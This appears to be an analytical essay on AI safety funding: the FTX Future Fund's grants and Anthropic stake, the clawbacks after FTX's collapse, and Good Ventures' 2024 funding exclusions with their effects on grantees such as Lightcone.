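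Some of the AI grants went to people whom larger funders rarely reached. Regrantors made more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 to university students for summer research, mostly on AI safety. They also paid for a nine-week course in machine learning safety for up to 100 students, and for prizes at two mainstream machine learning conferences. Through the open call, Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, received $1.5 million for a group to work on alignment theory. The staff gave this grant as an example of something they might not otherwise have considered. Together, these grants came to about $2.5 million, an eighth of the AI money.

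Other recipients were already familiar to funders. SFF has also supported Ought and AI Impacts, a research group that received up to $250,000 from the Future Fund to repeat a survey of AI researchers. Small grants were also available from the Long-Term Future Fund, whose typical AI grant was about $25,000. A commenter from that fund invited people who wanted money to learn new skills to apply there, and said it was better equipped than many regrantors to assess them.

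Regranting probably made the most difference for people who hadn't thought of applying to a fund, because a regrantor could suggest the idea and offer the money in the same conversation. Several regrantors said the role had also led them to start looking for people to encourage.

Any estimate of how much of the AI portfolio depended on the fund is guesswork, but it can be made separately for each of the fund's three channels. If other funders would have covered 80% of the staff-led money, 60% of the open-call money and 50% of the regrants, then $8.5 million of the AI work, or about 40%, would not have happened without the fund. If they would have covered 90%, 80% and 70%, the figure would be $4.8 million, or 23%. Covering these grants would also have left other funders with less money for their own projects. That matters less if they were short of good proposals, and the fund's trouble spending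 its own regranting budget suggests that they may have been.

### The investment in Anthropic

Bankman-Fried invested $500 million in the AI company Anthropic in late 2021, before the Future Fund existed, for about 13.5% of the company (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*). That was 25 times the fund's AI grants through June 2022 and nearly four times its grants to all causes.

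The investment also made up most of the money in the round. Anthropic announced that it had raised $580 million in a round led by Bankman-Fried, with Ellison, Singh and Jaan Tallinn among the other investors. The company had about 40 staff and had previously raised only $124 million. Bankman-Fried shared chief executive Dario Amodei's worries about powerful AI, and mutual acquaintances had put them in touch.

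People disagree about whether this was AI safety funding, for the same reason they disagree about the OpenAI grant. Anthropic said it would use the money to build infrastructure for large experiments on the safety of big models. That infrastructure also helps a company build more capable models, and Anthropic became one of the leading developers. The investment probably had a larger effect, good or bad, than anything the regrantors did.

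Unlike a grant, the investment also left FTX with an asset it could sell. Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024) reported that the stake, bought when Anthropic was valued at $3.4 billion, could fetch well over $2 billion. The stake sold for $1.34 billion, which went towards repaying creditors. Grigera Naón names the trading firm Jane Street and the Ford Foundation among the buyers. According to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*, Jane Street was to buy about $100 million of the shares in the first sale, and a company linked to the Abu Dhabi government nearly $500 million.

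At the price Anthropic was seeking for its stock market listing in November 2026, the same shares would have been worth about $35 billion. Moskovitz and Tuna have given away a little over $5 billion across all causes. If FTX had been solvent and Bankman-Fried had kept his promise to give his fortune away, AI safety funding would probably now be even more concentrated, with him as the largest donor.

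## What the FTX collapse did to grantees

In early November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, held much of its wealth in FTT, a token FTX had created. Customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, which couldn't pay them because it had misused their deposits. The FTX Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, according to *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022). FTX, Alameda and more than a hundred related companies filed for bankruptcy the next day.

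In their resignation letter, Beckstead and colleagues told grantees that they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably fail to honour many of its commitments. They offered to answer questions in their own time.

It is unclear how much grant money went unpaid. The two totals for FTX's grants differ by about $60 million. If the smaller one counts only money that reached recipients, the difference never arrived. Part of the gap probably has more ordinary causes, such as recipients turning down grants.

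### Promised money, paid money and plans

A grantee could lose a promised grant, have to return one it had already received, or be left with plans that relied on money nobody had formally promised.

Korbinian Kettnaker had to leave his PhD at Cambridge when his FTX funding fell through, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Collapse Robs Researchers of Funding* (2023). At least 20 researchers at top universities had grants of more than $100,000 each, and university projects had more than $13 million in total, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report (ABI, 2023). Grantees with binding agreements could file claims against the bankruptcy estate, the remaining assets to be divided among FTX's creditors, but lawyers warned at the time that there might be nothing left for anyone except FTX's customers.

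The Bankman-Fried family's foundation had promised the investigative newsroom ProPublica $5 million over three years for reporting on pandemics. ProPublica had received $1.6 million when FTX failed (ProPublica, 2022). It lost the remaining $3.4 million, and in November 2023 it agreed to return the $1.6 million.

Even nonprofits that had already received their grants found the money hard to use. They and their lawyers couldn't know whether a court would demand it back in a year or two. Some organisations didn't want to pay staff from these grants, either because of the legal risk or because the money might have come from fraud.

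The effect on people's plans is harder to measure. *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* (2025), by a freelance researcher who had received FTX money herself, describes a woman who quit her job and moved to another country because she assumed the money would always be there. Founders and other funders had made similar assumptions on a larger scale, since the fund had talked of giving away up to $1 billion a year. By one 2023 estimate, the causes it supported could expect several hundred million dollars a year less than they could have expected a year earlier.

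### Why honest recipients had to give money back

Suppose a company owes its customers $100 million and has $60 million, so they can expect 60 cents on the dollar. If it gives $10 million to a charity just before filing for bankruptcy, they can expect 50 cents. American law therefore lets the bankruptcy estate demand some earlier payments back, a process called a clawback.

Payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing, a period that for FTX began in mid-August 2022, are the most exposed to clawback. The 90-day rule exists to stop a failing company from paying its favourite creditors ahead of the rest, and it applies even if nobody meant any harm. Some lawyers whom grantees consulted thought it very unlikely to cover grants, perhaps because a charity that receives a gift isn't obviously a creditor paid ahead of others.

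The rule on fraudulent transfers reaches back two years, and some state laws extend it further. It covers payments that a company made to cheat its creditors, and also honest payments if the company was insolvent and got much less in return. The estate can ask for either kind of payment back. A donor gets nothing of financial value for a gift, so a charity that knew nothing about the fraud and did the work it had promised could still owe the whole sum.

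Grantees could still face claims from FTX's bankruptcy estate after spending the money. The estate could also pursue grants made through FTX Foundation, a nonprofit that hadn't filed for bankruptcy, because it could trace the money through the foundation. People who had worked for their pay were much safer. The estate could hardly pursue a researcher on a nonprofit's payroll, because she had given value for her salary. It could still pursue the nonprofit that had paid her out of an FTX grant.

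A 1998 federal law shields some charitable gifts from clawback in bankruptcy, but only gifts by individuals. Habryka, whose nonprofit Lightcone was fighting a clawback, thinks bankruptcy law treats nonprofits badly and that extending the 1998 law to foundations or companies would have been a substantial improvement. A commenter replied that this wouldn't have helped with FTX, because the law doesn't protect gifts from a donor who meant to defraud creditors. The commenter also worried that a much shorter look-back period would let a failing company give its remaining money to charity. A charity that spends stolen money has at least done some of its work, while the people the money came from got nothing. That seems right to me as a matter of fairness between charities and customers, but it doesn't make repayment any easier for the charities.

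The FTX estate had two years to sue grantees. According to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* (2025), the deadline passed in November 2024, and a demand letter alone didn't extend it. Grantees who had signed an agreement to pause the time limit could still be sued, and recipients abroad may be at risk too. One grantee in New Zealand was waiting for that country's six-year limit to run out but wasn't very worried that American lawyers would pursue a small grant there.

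### What recipients gave back

By the spring of 2024 the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing them, according to a court-appointed examiner quoted by Open Philanthropy's lawyers in *FTX Examiner Report* (2024). The estate's lawyers worked down a list of more than 1,200 donations, starting with the largest, and concluded that the smallest would cost more to pursue than they would bring in. Many people with grants under $50,000 still received letters.

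The $70 million was a small part of what the estate recovered. Its Anthropic shares alone brought in $1.34 billion. Fortune (2024) reported that FTX won court approval in October 2024 to repay its customers in full. But the repayments were based on the dollar value of their holdings when FTX failed, and bitcoin had risen about sixfold by 2025, so many customers still lost heavily.

The largest documented repayment came from Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and other projects. *EV updates* reports that the charities paid the estate $26,786,503, everything they had received from FTX in 2022. The American charity paid $22.54 million of this under a settlement that FTX asked a Delaware judge to approve in November 2023 (Cameron 2023, *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations*). In exchange,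 the estate dropped its claim to about $2.7 million from 2018 and 2019. The court papers discussed in *Habryka's Quick takes* show that most of the American money had been for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview, with about $750,000 for the Long-Term Future Fund.

Effective Ventures said that no project would have to cover the cost from new donations, because the money either came from FTX originally or came from a donor who supported this use. Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy was paying. Effective Ventures also decided to turn its projects into independent organisations, partly because the FTX collapse had shown the drawbacks of keeping so many in one legal entity.

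Several AI safety organisations had FTX money too. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on alignment theory, had a $1.25 million grant and had spent little of it. ARC's *Funding from FTX* (2022) said that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and that the decision to return it was easy because other supporters were happy to fill the gap. By 2024 ARC had returned the grant, less legal and administrative costs. Open Philanthropy also gave ARC $1.25 million, over two years, in the month of the collapse, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)*. Open Philanthropy doesn't describe its grant as a replacement, but the matching sum makes that likely.

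The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, received at least $6.5 million from FTX in 2022, about a third of the total value of the AI grants on the Future Fund's June list. In October 2023 the FTX estate asked the court to make the center hand over information about the payments, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university research on threats to humanity, announced that it had returned all its FTX funds after settlement talks.

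Universities and small institutes also had to decide whether to return FTX money. Stanford promised to return gifts, mostly for pandemic research, that a lawsuit put at about $5.5 million, Fortune (2023) reported. The Topos Institute, a mathematics research group, had received a $30,000 regrant for a research retreat. It started returning the money eight days after the bankruptcy and explained why in *Statement on Topos and the FTX Foundation* (2022).

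### The organisation that had spent the money

By Habryka's account, Lightcone received about $4 million from FTX between March and October 2022 and had spent or committed almost all of it by November, mostly on shared offices and on the forums LessWrong and AI Alignment Forum. The FTX estate then asked Lightcone for $4.9 million, according to Longterm Wiki, which cites the Guardian. About $1 million of that was a deposit FTX had put up for Lightcone's purchase of a property. The sale closed a week before the bankruptcy, and the company holding the deposit couldn't find anyone at FTX to return it to.

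Lightcone had roughly $900,000 in cash and other assets and offered the estate about $700,000 of it. The estate rejected the offer without a counter-offer and later sued. Habryka had left some of the estate's letters unanswered in 2023 because every lawyer he interviewed advised him to wait. He now thinks that was a mistake.

He asked Lightcone's two largest funders, Open Philanthropy and SFF, for money to repay the creditors. Open Philanthropy declined. SFF gave barely enough to cover Lightcone's existing debts, and Lightcone was in the red until about the third quarter of 2023. Lightcone eventually settled, and in an anonymous forum post, CinnasVerses quotes it as saying that Jaan Tallinn and SFF's operating company helped fund the settlement.

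If that is right, and Habryka's guess about Effective Ventures is too, the field's remaining donors helped repay Bankman-Fried's donations, and money that Tallinn or Good Ventures could have spent on new research went to FTX's creditors instead.

Most individuals faced no legal claims, so whether to return a grant was a matter of conscience. The freelance researcher in *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* had received $33,000 and spent 80% of it before the collapse. She spent months offering the rest to the estate, got no answer, and planned to give it to Feeding America, a hunger charity. She argued that people should give up what they hadn't yet spent or earned, because a thief who steals for good causes shouldn't succeed in funding them. She thought doing the right thing was easy for her because she had savings and other clients.

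### Open Philanthropy's pause and its call to grantees

Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but within days of the collapse it paused most new funding commitments in AI risk, biosecurity and effective altruism community building, expecting the pause to last about a month. It kept its existing commitments and still made some urgent grants, especially small ones. The field's two largest philanthropic funders of 2022 were therefore closed to most new requests at the same time.

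Its main reason was that it expected to raise the standard a project must meet to get funding. For example, if it could afford to fund 100 of 150 equally good proposals, and FTX's former grantees submitted 75 more of the same quality, it could fund only 44% of the proposals instead of two thirds. About 33 of the original applicants would then lose a grant they would otherwise have had, even if they had never received money from FTX.

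Open Philanthropy's capital had also shrunk over the previous year as stocks fell, including Meta's, while its spending had been rising. It still expected to give billions of dollars to these areas over the coming decades.

Some people in the field thought the remaining funders should spend more, not less, for a year or so. They argued that the projects had lost their money but still had their researchers and ideas, and had already been vetted, so an extra dollar should do unusually much good. Others replied that FTX's backing alone didn't make a project worth saving, and that three months of money to wind down would often be kinder and cheaper. One suggestion was to ask the Future Fund's former staff which grants they were most enthusiastic about and start with those.

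After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply for funding. It accepted applications from people who had never received their grant money, wanted to set it aside for creditors, or had been hurt in other ways, such as by losing an expected regrant from a grantee. Their work had to fall within Open Philanthropy's focus areas. It judged them by the same standard as other applicants, though it gave some weight to stability, and warned that it might reject a sizeable share. The form was short, and applicants could attach their Future Fund proposals. Open Philanthropy prioritized applicants with urgent needs and strong projects.

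One reader asked whether Open Philanthropy would insure grantees against clawbacks, which might have spared many people a lot of worry for little money, but it didn't plan to. Another reader pointed out that insurance could make lawsuits more likely, because lawyers are more eager to sue someone who can pay.

Open Philanthropy's programme paid $753,162 to help individuals change their career plans, according to its grant page. At $25,000 each, that would cover 30 people. Open Philanthropy lists grants that replaced organisations' FTX money among its ordinary grants, so the total it spent on replacing FTX money could be many times higher.

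Other replacements were small and mostly came later. In 2023 Lightspeed Grants offered about $5 million, Manifund about $2 million and the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports research on new technologies, up to $1.2 million. These add up to about a quarter of the Future Fund's AI grants, and some of the money came from donors who were already giving, such as Tallinn. Lightspeed alone had about 600 applicants.

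### How much the field lost

In July 2023 McAleese forecast that the main funders would give about 30% less to AI safety in 2023 than in 2022. McAleese estimated that the three remaining funds gave about $80 million in 2023. Together, these figures would imply a 2022 total of about $114 million, with $32 million from the Future Fund and $82 million from the others. On those figures, the other funders replaced none of the lost money in the first year.

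SFF doubled its giving in 2023, so the shortfall would have come from Open Philanthropy, whose AI safety grants may have fallen from around $60 million to $46 million. The pause and the higher bar could explain this drop, but so could a few large multi-year grants made in 2022. Other observers thought McAleese's forecast for Open Philanthropy was too low, and if they were right, the drop was smaller.

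The loss was larger if it includes the grants the Future Fund would have gone on to make. The fund awarded the $32 million in under six months. At that rate, it would have given more than $60 million in a full year, which is more than Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety in 2023.

The next table shows what 2023 funding would have been if the Future Fund had given only another $32 million and the other funders had given the same.

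| Funder | 2023 ($m) | Share | 2023 with FTX ($m) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 46 | 57% | 46 | 41% |
| SFF | 30 | 38% | 30 | 27% |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 4 | 5% | 4 | 4% |
| FTX Future Fund | 0 | 0% | 32 | 29% |
| Total | 80 | | 112 | |
| Equivalent number of equal-sized funders | 2.1 | | 3.1 | |

The people hit hardest were probably those with no savings and no second funder, such as students, career changers and researchers with a single small grant. An organisation like ARC could set $1.25 million aside and keep operating, whereas a student who had lost a stipend had to find another one within weeks. The worst-placed organisations had already spent the money and had too little cash to settle.

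The collapse also reduced traffic and activity at practically everything close to effective altruism, according to Lightcone's late-2024 appeal, *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*. Groups facing a claim couldn't discuss it freely. Open Philanthropy's lawyers warned people online to assume that FTX's lawyers were reading their comments.

### Recovery and reliance on Open Philanthropy

The field's total funding recovered quickly. In 2024 Open Philanthropy alone committed $168 million to AI safety, more than the implied total for all philanthropic funders in 2022, although the 2024 figure uses a broader definition of AI safety. ARC, the Center for AI Safety and Lightcone all survived the collapse.

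But this is weaker evidence than it looks. Projects that closed or never started leave few records, and the headcount estimates wouldn't show a dip in 2023 because they apply each organisation's present size to earlier years. OpenAI also released ChatGPT less than three weeks after the bankruptcy. Without the surge of public interest in AI that followed, the collapse might have done much more lasting harm.

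The balance between funders took longer to recover. The equivalent number of equal-sized funders in the table fell from 3.1 to 2.1 without FTX and to 1.9 in 2025. It returned to about 3 only in 2026, by a somewhat different count. For some of that time, the largest funder, Open Philanthropy, also had very few people to review applications. In September 2023, Ajeya Cotra was its only grantmaker working mainly on technical AI safety. By then, people in the field were saying that alignment was short of money again, after years of being short of good projects.

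FTX had been a poor safeguard against relying on Open Philanthropy, since all its money depended on one fraudulent business. Some grantees had still valued having another funder. In the comments on the resignation letter, Habryka said he had heard that Bankman-Fried lied more than most people, though nobody he spoke to expected fraud on this scale. He took FTX's money anyway, partly because doing so left more Open Philanthropy money for others and partly because he thought it would give Lightcone more independence.

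After the collapse, Lightcone depended on Open Philanthropy and SFF. By late 2024 it had about $200,000 in the bank and needed $3 million for the following year. It told readers that its past funders could largely no longer support it, or expected to give less, for reasons that had little to do with the quality of its work.

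## What Good Ventures stopped funding in 2024

Good Ventures, one of the funders Lightcone had lost, still had billions of dollars to give away. In June 2024 it announced that it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes" and, by default, wouldn't enter new causes in the near term. It said the cuts amounted to less than 5% of its yearly grants overall and less than 10% of any one focus area, and it expected its total giving to keep rising. It stressed that the decision was its own, not Open Philanthropy's staff's.

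### The areas it left

Good Ventures told the affected grantees privately and didn't publish a list. In *An update from Good Ventures* (2024), Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, apologised to them for the surprise. His one example of work that Good Ventures wouldn't fund was research on whether digital minds, meaning AI systems that might have experiences, deserve moral consideration. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore it.

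Other people pieced together the rest. By one outside list from late 2024, the AI-related exclusions were:

- many Republican-leaning think tanks, such as the Foundation for American Innovation
- "post-alignment" problems, which people would still face if AI did what they intended, such as digital sentience and how to regulate explosive economic growth
- the rationality community, a network of people interested in clear reasoning that grew up around the forum LessWrong and includes Lightcone and MIRI
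- outreach to high school students

Outside AI, Good Ventures also left work on the welfare of wild animals, insects and shrimp.

The list simplifies the policy. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker wrote around the end of 2024 that Good Ventures had ruled out only some kinds of right-of-centre policy advocacy, and that the boundary was fuzzy.

### The donors' reasons

Good Ventures said it had expanded too quickly, because every new area took its leaders' time and energy, and that it wanted to concentrate on fewer strategies that they believed in more. One reader asked why research on digital minds would take more of the donors' attention than technical AI safety. Habryka guessed that "limited capacity" was a euphemism, and that Moskovitz and Tuna either didn't value the work or worried it would hurt their reputation.

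In the comments on *An update from Good Ventures*, Moskovitz wrote that he thought the abandoned areas were valuable in expectation but had downsides for the movement and for him and his wife. Work on digital minds, for example, could give people the idea that AI safety is about conscious machines turning on humanity, when AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways. He later took back part of this reply because readers had misunderstood it. He wrote that "PR risk" was too narrow a description. He said energy, attention, tolerance for stress and political influence were all scarcer than money, and Good Ventures had been treating them as unlimited.

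He had first tried to cut individual grants, but found that his impression of a grant when it was made didn't predict well whether he would regret it. So he made broad cuts where his conviction was low and the potential for trouble was high. He also said he didn't trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to leave the choices to its staff. Tuna, by contrast, told Stanford PACS in 2026 that she had changed her mind most about the importance of letting the people with the deepest understanding set the direction, even where it felt less intuitive to her.

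A donor who doesn't want to answer for every grant could give a large sum to an independent organisation and let it choose the recipients. Moskovitz had proposed this, but his team told him it was naive to expect critics to distinguish the organisation's choices from his own. He gave an example from San Francisco, where many people blamed him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney he hadn't voted for. In 2019, Good Ventures had made a grant for unrelated work to a group that backed Boudin in later years.

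He objected more to the rationality community's culture. Its members try to judge an argument separately from whatever else the person making it believes, and he thought this had drawn in people with fringe opinions. Habryka replied that the community was very selective about whom it respected.

### The objections

Habryka's main complaint was that the new policy worked as a blacklist. He argued that it excluded people for their methods, associations or conclusions, even when they were working on a problem that Good Ventures cared about. If Good Ventures had only chosen fewer priorities, he said, Lightcone would still have qualified, since it works on AI safety. He asked Moskovitz to let Open Philanthropy's staff judge whether Lightcone's work helped. Moskovitz more or less accepted Habryka's description of the policy, and said that it had needed to be broad.

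Habryka also thought the cuts would drive away other donors, because unusual ideas had attracted Tallinn, Jed McCaleb and Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. But Moskovitz thought the movement had been getting less appealing to other funders. Yudkowsky's essays brought Tallinn in before Good Ventures existed, so Tallinn's case doesn't show that Good Ventures' grants to unusual work attracted anyone.

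Another commenter pointed out that most of the bad press in the previous year had concerned areas Good Ventures was keeping, such as AI risk. Moskovitz still expected that doing less would attract less bad press. Another worry was that donors who replaced him might be less careful about publicity, while reporters kept linking the results to him.

Some people welcomed the news. After reading Moskovitz's replies, one commenter thought it healthier for projects to get money from people who wholeheartedly believe in them, even if some good projects might not survive the change. That seems right if such people exist and have enough money, which wasn't obvious for AI safety in 2024.

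### What happened to Lightcone

Lightcone's three big funders in 2022 were the FTX Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and SFF. It cut its annual spending from about $8 million that year to about $3 million by the end of 2023.

Open Philanthropy had started to withdraw from Lightcone Infrastructure before the June 2024 announcement. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* lists two final grants totaling $2.96 million over two years, or about $1.5 million a year, which was half of Lightcone's reduced budget. LessWrong and some new projects got $2.59 million, and the other $370,000 was an "exit grant" for everything else Lightcone did. After the announcement, Good Ventures wouldn't accept a recommendation to renew even the LessWrong grant, although according to Habryka most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff still thought it was well worth funding.

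SFF couldn't make up the difference. In *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Habryka wrote that about half of SFF's recommenders usually have to stay out of decisions about Lightcone because they are his friends. The $1.7 million that Tallinn and SFF's operating company had put towards Lightcone's FTX settlement also counted as an advance on future donations, so Tallinn would pay only half of what SFF recommended for Lightcone until the withheld money totalled $1.29 million. Habryka roughly estimated that Lightcone was left with a sixth of its old funding, since two of its three funders had gone and the third had halved its support.

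Individual donors filled most of the gap. Buterin and McCaleb gave $1 million each in 2023, and Scott Alexander gave $100,000. In 2025, donations to Lightcone roughly matched the $3.1 million it needed beyond its own earnings. Its conference venue, Lighthaven, brought in $3.2 million, nearly enough to cover the venue's costs.

The next year, Lightcone Infrastructure asked for $2 million and said it would probably shut down if it couldn't raise $1.4 million. By June 2026, *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155 raised, a smaller margin than the year before.

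Lightcone survived, but unlike most grantees, it can ask the roughly three million people who visit LessWrong each year for money. A research group with no public audience has to find another foundation. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that had relied on Good Ventures for much of its animal work, described its position in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*. The Navigation Fund, McCaleb's foundation, had agreed to pay for Rethink Priorities' insect research through 2026, but the organisation's other invertebrate and wild animal projects had no secure funding. It had probably also lost money for digital sentience work, and had raised some to replace it, but without long-term commitments.

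### Why one donor's exclusions matter so much

Donors often exclude certain work from their funding, and in most fields this causes little concern. How much an exclusion matters depends on the donor's size and how other donors respond.

Suppose a field has $100 million a year, and one area contains a fifth of the good opportunities, so it should get $20 million. Suppose also that the value of an extra dollar in an area halves whenever the area's funding doubles, and that a donor then leaves the area and spends all its money elsewhere.

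| Donor that leaves | What the others do | Area gets ($m) | Value of an extra dollar there, compared with elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million donor | Spread their money as before | 18 | 1.1 times |
| $60 million donor | Spread their money as before | 8 | 2.9 times |
| $60 million donor | Move in to fill the gap | 20 | the same |

In the last row, the other donors put half of their $40 million into the abandoned area, and the exclusion does no harm. For that to happen, they need to know about the gap, agree that the area is worthwhile, and have the staff to find good projects in it. Good Ventures provided more than half of the field's philanthropic money and hadn't published which areas it was leaving. Moskovitz said more detail would give people more to attack, meaning mainly effective altruists who wanted to argue over exactly what was excluded. His reason is understandable, but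 withholding the detail also made the gaps harder for other donors to see.

The outside list from late 2024 included an estimate that groups in the excluded categories had access to only about a quarter of the field's philanthropic money. In that year's SFF round, their projects had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good as others to get funding. This is consistent with the table if other donors shifted some money to these groups, but not enough to replace what they had lost.

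The table doesn't show the effect on people who never apply. If one donor supplies most of the money, researchers have a reason to avoid anything the donor might dislike, especially if it's unclear what the donor won't fund. Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had had a chilling effect, said he hadn't intended it, and promised to try to reduce it.

### Could outside donors do two to five times as much good?

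In its October 2025 appeal for more AI safety funders, Coefficient Giving claimed that it could typically recommend outside donors grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grant, the one Good Ventures would drop first if it had slightly less money. Coefficient Giving gave four reasons for this claim but no calculation.

Two of the reasons don't support the number. One was that AI safety as a whole has too little money, but that shortage raises the value of Good Ventures' last dollar just as much as anyone else's. Another was that new funders could correct Coefficient's blind spots, but the claim is about grants that Coefficient's own staff recommend, which don't include opportunities the staff overlook.

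The argument from excluded areas is much better. The estimate from the 2024 SFF round suggests a multiplier of 1.5 to 3 in those areas. In the $100 million example, an extra dollar in the abandoned area would be worth five times as much only if the area got less than $5 million instead of $20 million.

The remaining reason is a kind of matching. Many grantees want only a minority of their income to come from Good Ventures, so a dollar from someone else can let them accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures. This less than doubles the value of the donation, because Good Ventures would otherwise have spent its dollar on something else. If the grantee's work is worth 2 units per dollar and Good Ventures' marginal grant is worth 1, the outside dollar adds 2, the extra Good Ventures dollar adds 2, and the loss elsewhere is 1, for a gain of 3. If the grantee is no better than the marginal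 grant, the gain is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and the match adds nothing. A multiplier of 5 requires a grantee that is three times as good as the marginal grant and still turns down money to keep its funding balanced. There may be a few of these, but surely not many. The two effects also can't be multiplied together, because Good Ventures doesn't match donations to groups that it won't fund.

There is a little direct evidence on the cost-effectiveness of the groups Good Ventures dropped. In 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed people it thought were doing good work, asked what had helped them get there, and worked out each programme's cost per unit of impact. SPARC, a summer programme for talented high school students, cost $9, LessWrong $46, 80,000 Hours $88, and the Centre for Effective Altruism with its forum $223. LessWrong, which Good Ventures later dropped, therefore looked roughly two to five times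 as cost-effective as two organisations outside the abandoned areas. But the Center for Applied Rationality, which Good Ventures also dropped, came last at $273. These figures are average costs of past work, and an extra dollar could do much less.

Against the claim, the Open Philanthropy grantmaker who described the fuzzy boundary also said that a lack of money wasn't holding back right-of-centre AI policy work. According to the grantmaker, other donors had millions of dollars available, perhaps tens of millions, but years of searching had turned up only a few projects good enough to recommend. If so, another donor in that area would have had trouble finding projects to fund.

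My guess is that 2 was realistic in 2025 for a donor willing to fund the excluded areas, and that 5 applied to a few unusual grants. Both figures would fall as more money arrived. Coefficient was recruiting donors when it published the range, and Good Ventures had reopened some of the excluded areas the day before.

### Why policy groups need several donors

Unlike a proof, a policy group's advice is useful only if officials believe the funder didn't influence it, and they look at who the funder is. Coefficient Giving argued that right-of-centre groups benefit from recognisably right-of-centre funders, and European groups from recognisably European ones. By the end of 2024 there were probably more than 20 AI think tanks outside the United States, and many of them didn't want to appear influenced by an American organisation.

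In the autumn of 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology experts in government. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million to pay Horizon's first group of fellows. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate's work on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

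Open Philanthropy also funded think tanks. It had given $97 million to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which advises on AI and national security and got almost all its funding from Open Philanthropy. It had also given the RAND Corporation more than $15 million that spring for work on AI and biosecurity.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared the network would shift Congress's attention from present harms, such as bias and misinformation, to licensing rules that protect the leading AI companies. Tim Stretton, who works on congressional oversight, said fellows had a conflict of interest when they worked on issues in which their funder had a stake, and cited Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came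 from.

Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows, and that many of its policy grantees didn't share its concerns about catastrophe. He said it was misguided to think that Open Philanthropy or its funders acted for financial gain, and that rules for the most advanced models would burden the large companies most. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from his investment in Anthropic back into philanthropy. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme pursued no particular policy goals and didn't screen applicants for their beliefs about AI.

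The reply on motives is believable, but it doesn't address Skaggs's point, which would hold even if every funder had good motives. The answer on selection also has a weakness. Politico found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said it didn't expect any particular worldview.

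Other outlets quickly picked up Politico's story. Fortune (2023) described the organisation as "covertly wielding influence across Washington". A week after Politico's report, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) linked several new policy groups to effective altruism and to funders such as Moskovitz. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, retold Politico's story as one about a "left-wing billionaire-backed" philanthropy. Raji had worried that the money would help big companies, so some critics now saw the grants as industry capture while others saw them as left-wing influence. A group with several donors of different politics could have answered these criticisms by pointing to its other funders.

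It's hard to say how much damage this did. The Senate offices that responded defended their fellows, and the Senate Commerce Committee had already hired its fellow full-time. Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, so the programme kept growing. The damage was probably more to trust in the next think tank with the same funder, which nobody can measure.

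Grantees also bear some of the risk from a donor's politics. Moskovitz wrote in 2024 that he was anxious about retribution for his and Tuna's national political work. After Republicans won the White House and both houses of Congress that November, the field needed conservative policy groups more than before, but its largest donor had recently stopped funding many of them. Other donors might have suited those groups better anyway, if any had offered them money.

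It is unclear whether the coverage contributed to the withdrawal. In a 2025 podcast, *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, Habryka said that Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation between mid-2023 and early 2024. He said that a project then had to be *obviously* low-risk, because the staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts called the episode pretty one-sided.

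### What has changed since

Open Philanthropy responded to the withdrawal by looking for other donors sooner than it had planned. Berger called relying on one funder a "structural risk". In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025), he described a major change of direction as Good Ventures neared its target level of spending.

According to an update added to Berger's original announcement on 1 October 2025, Good Ventures was again open to recommendations on digital minds. It would also consider, case by case, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and some research on the long-term future. Other funders have also moved into digital minds, either before that update or since. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists a Digital Minds Fund at Longview and includes AI welfare among Macroscopic's priorities.

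The update didn't mention the rationality community. But in 2026 Moskovitz joined SFF's main round as a funder and was expected to join the first round of Habryka's Lightcone Commons. Both rely on other people's evaluations, as would the independent fund he once proposed, but they let him see the likely grants before he commits money.

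## Who approves grants at Coefficient Giving in 2026

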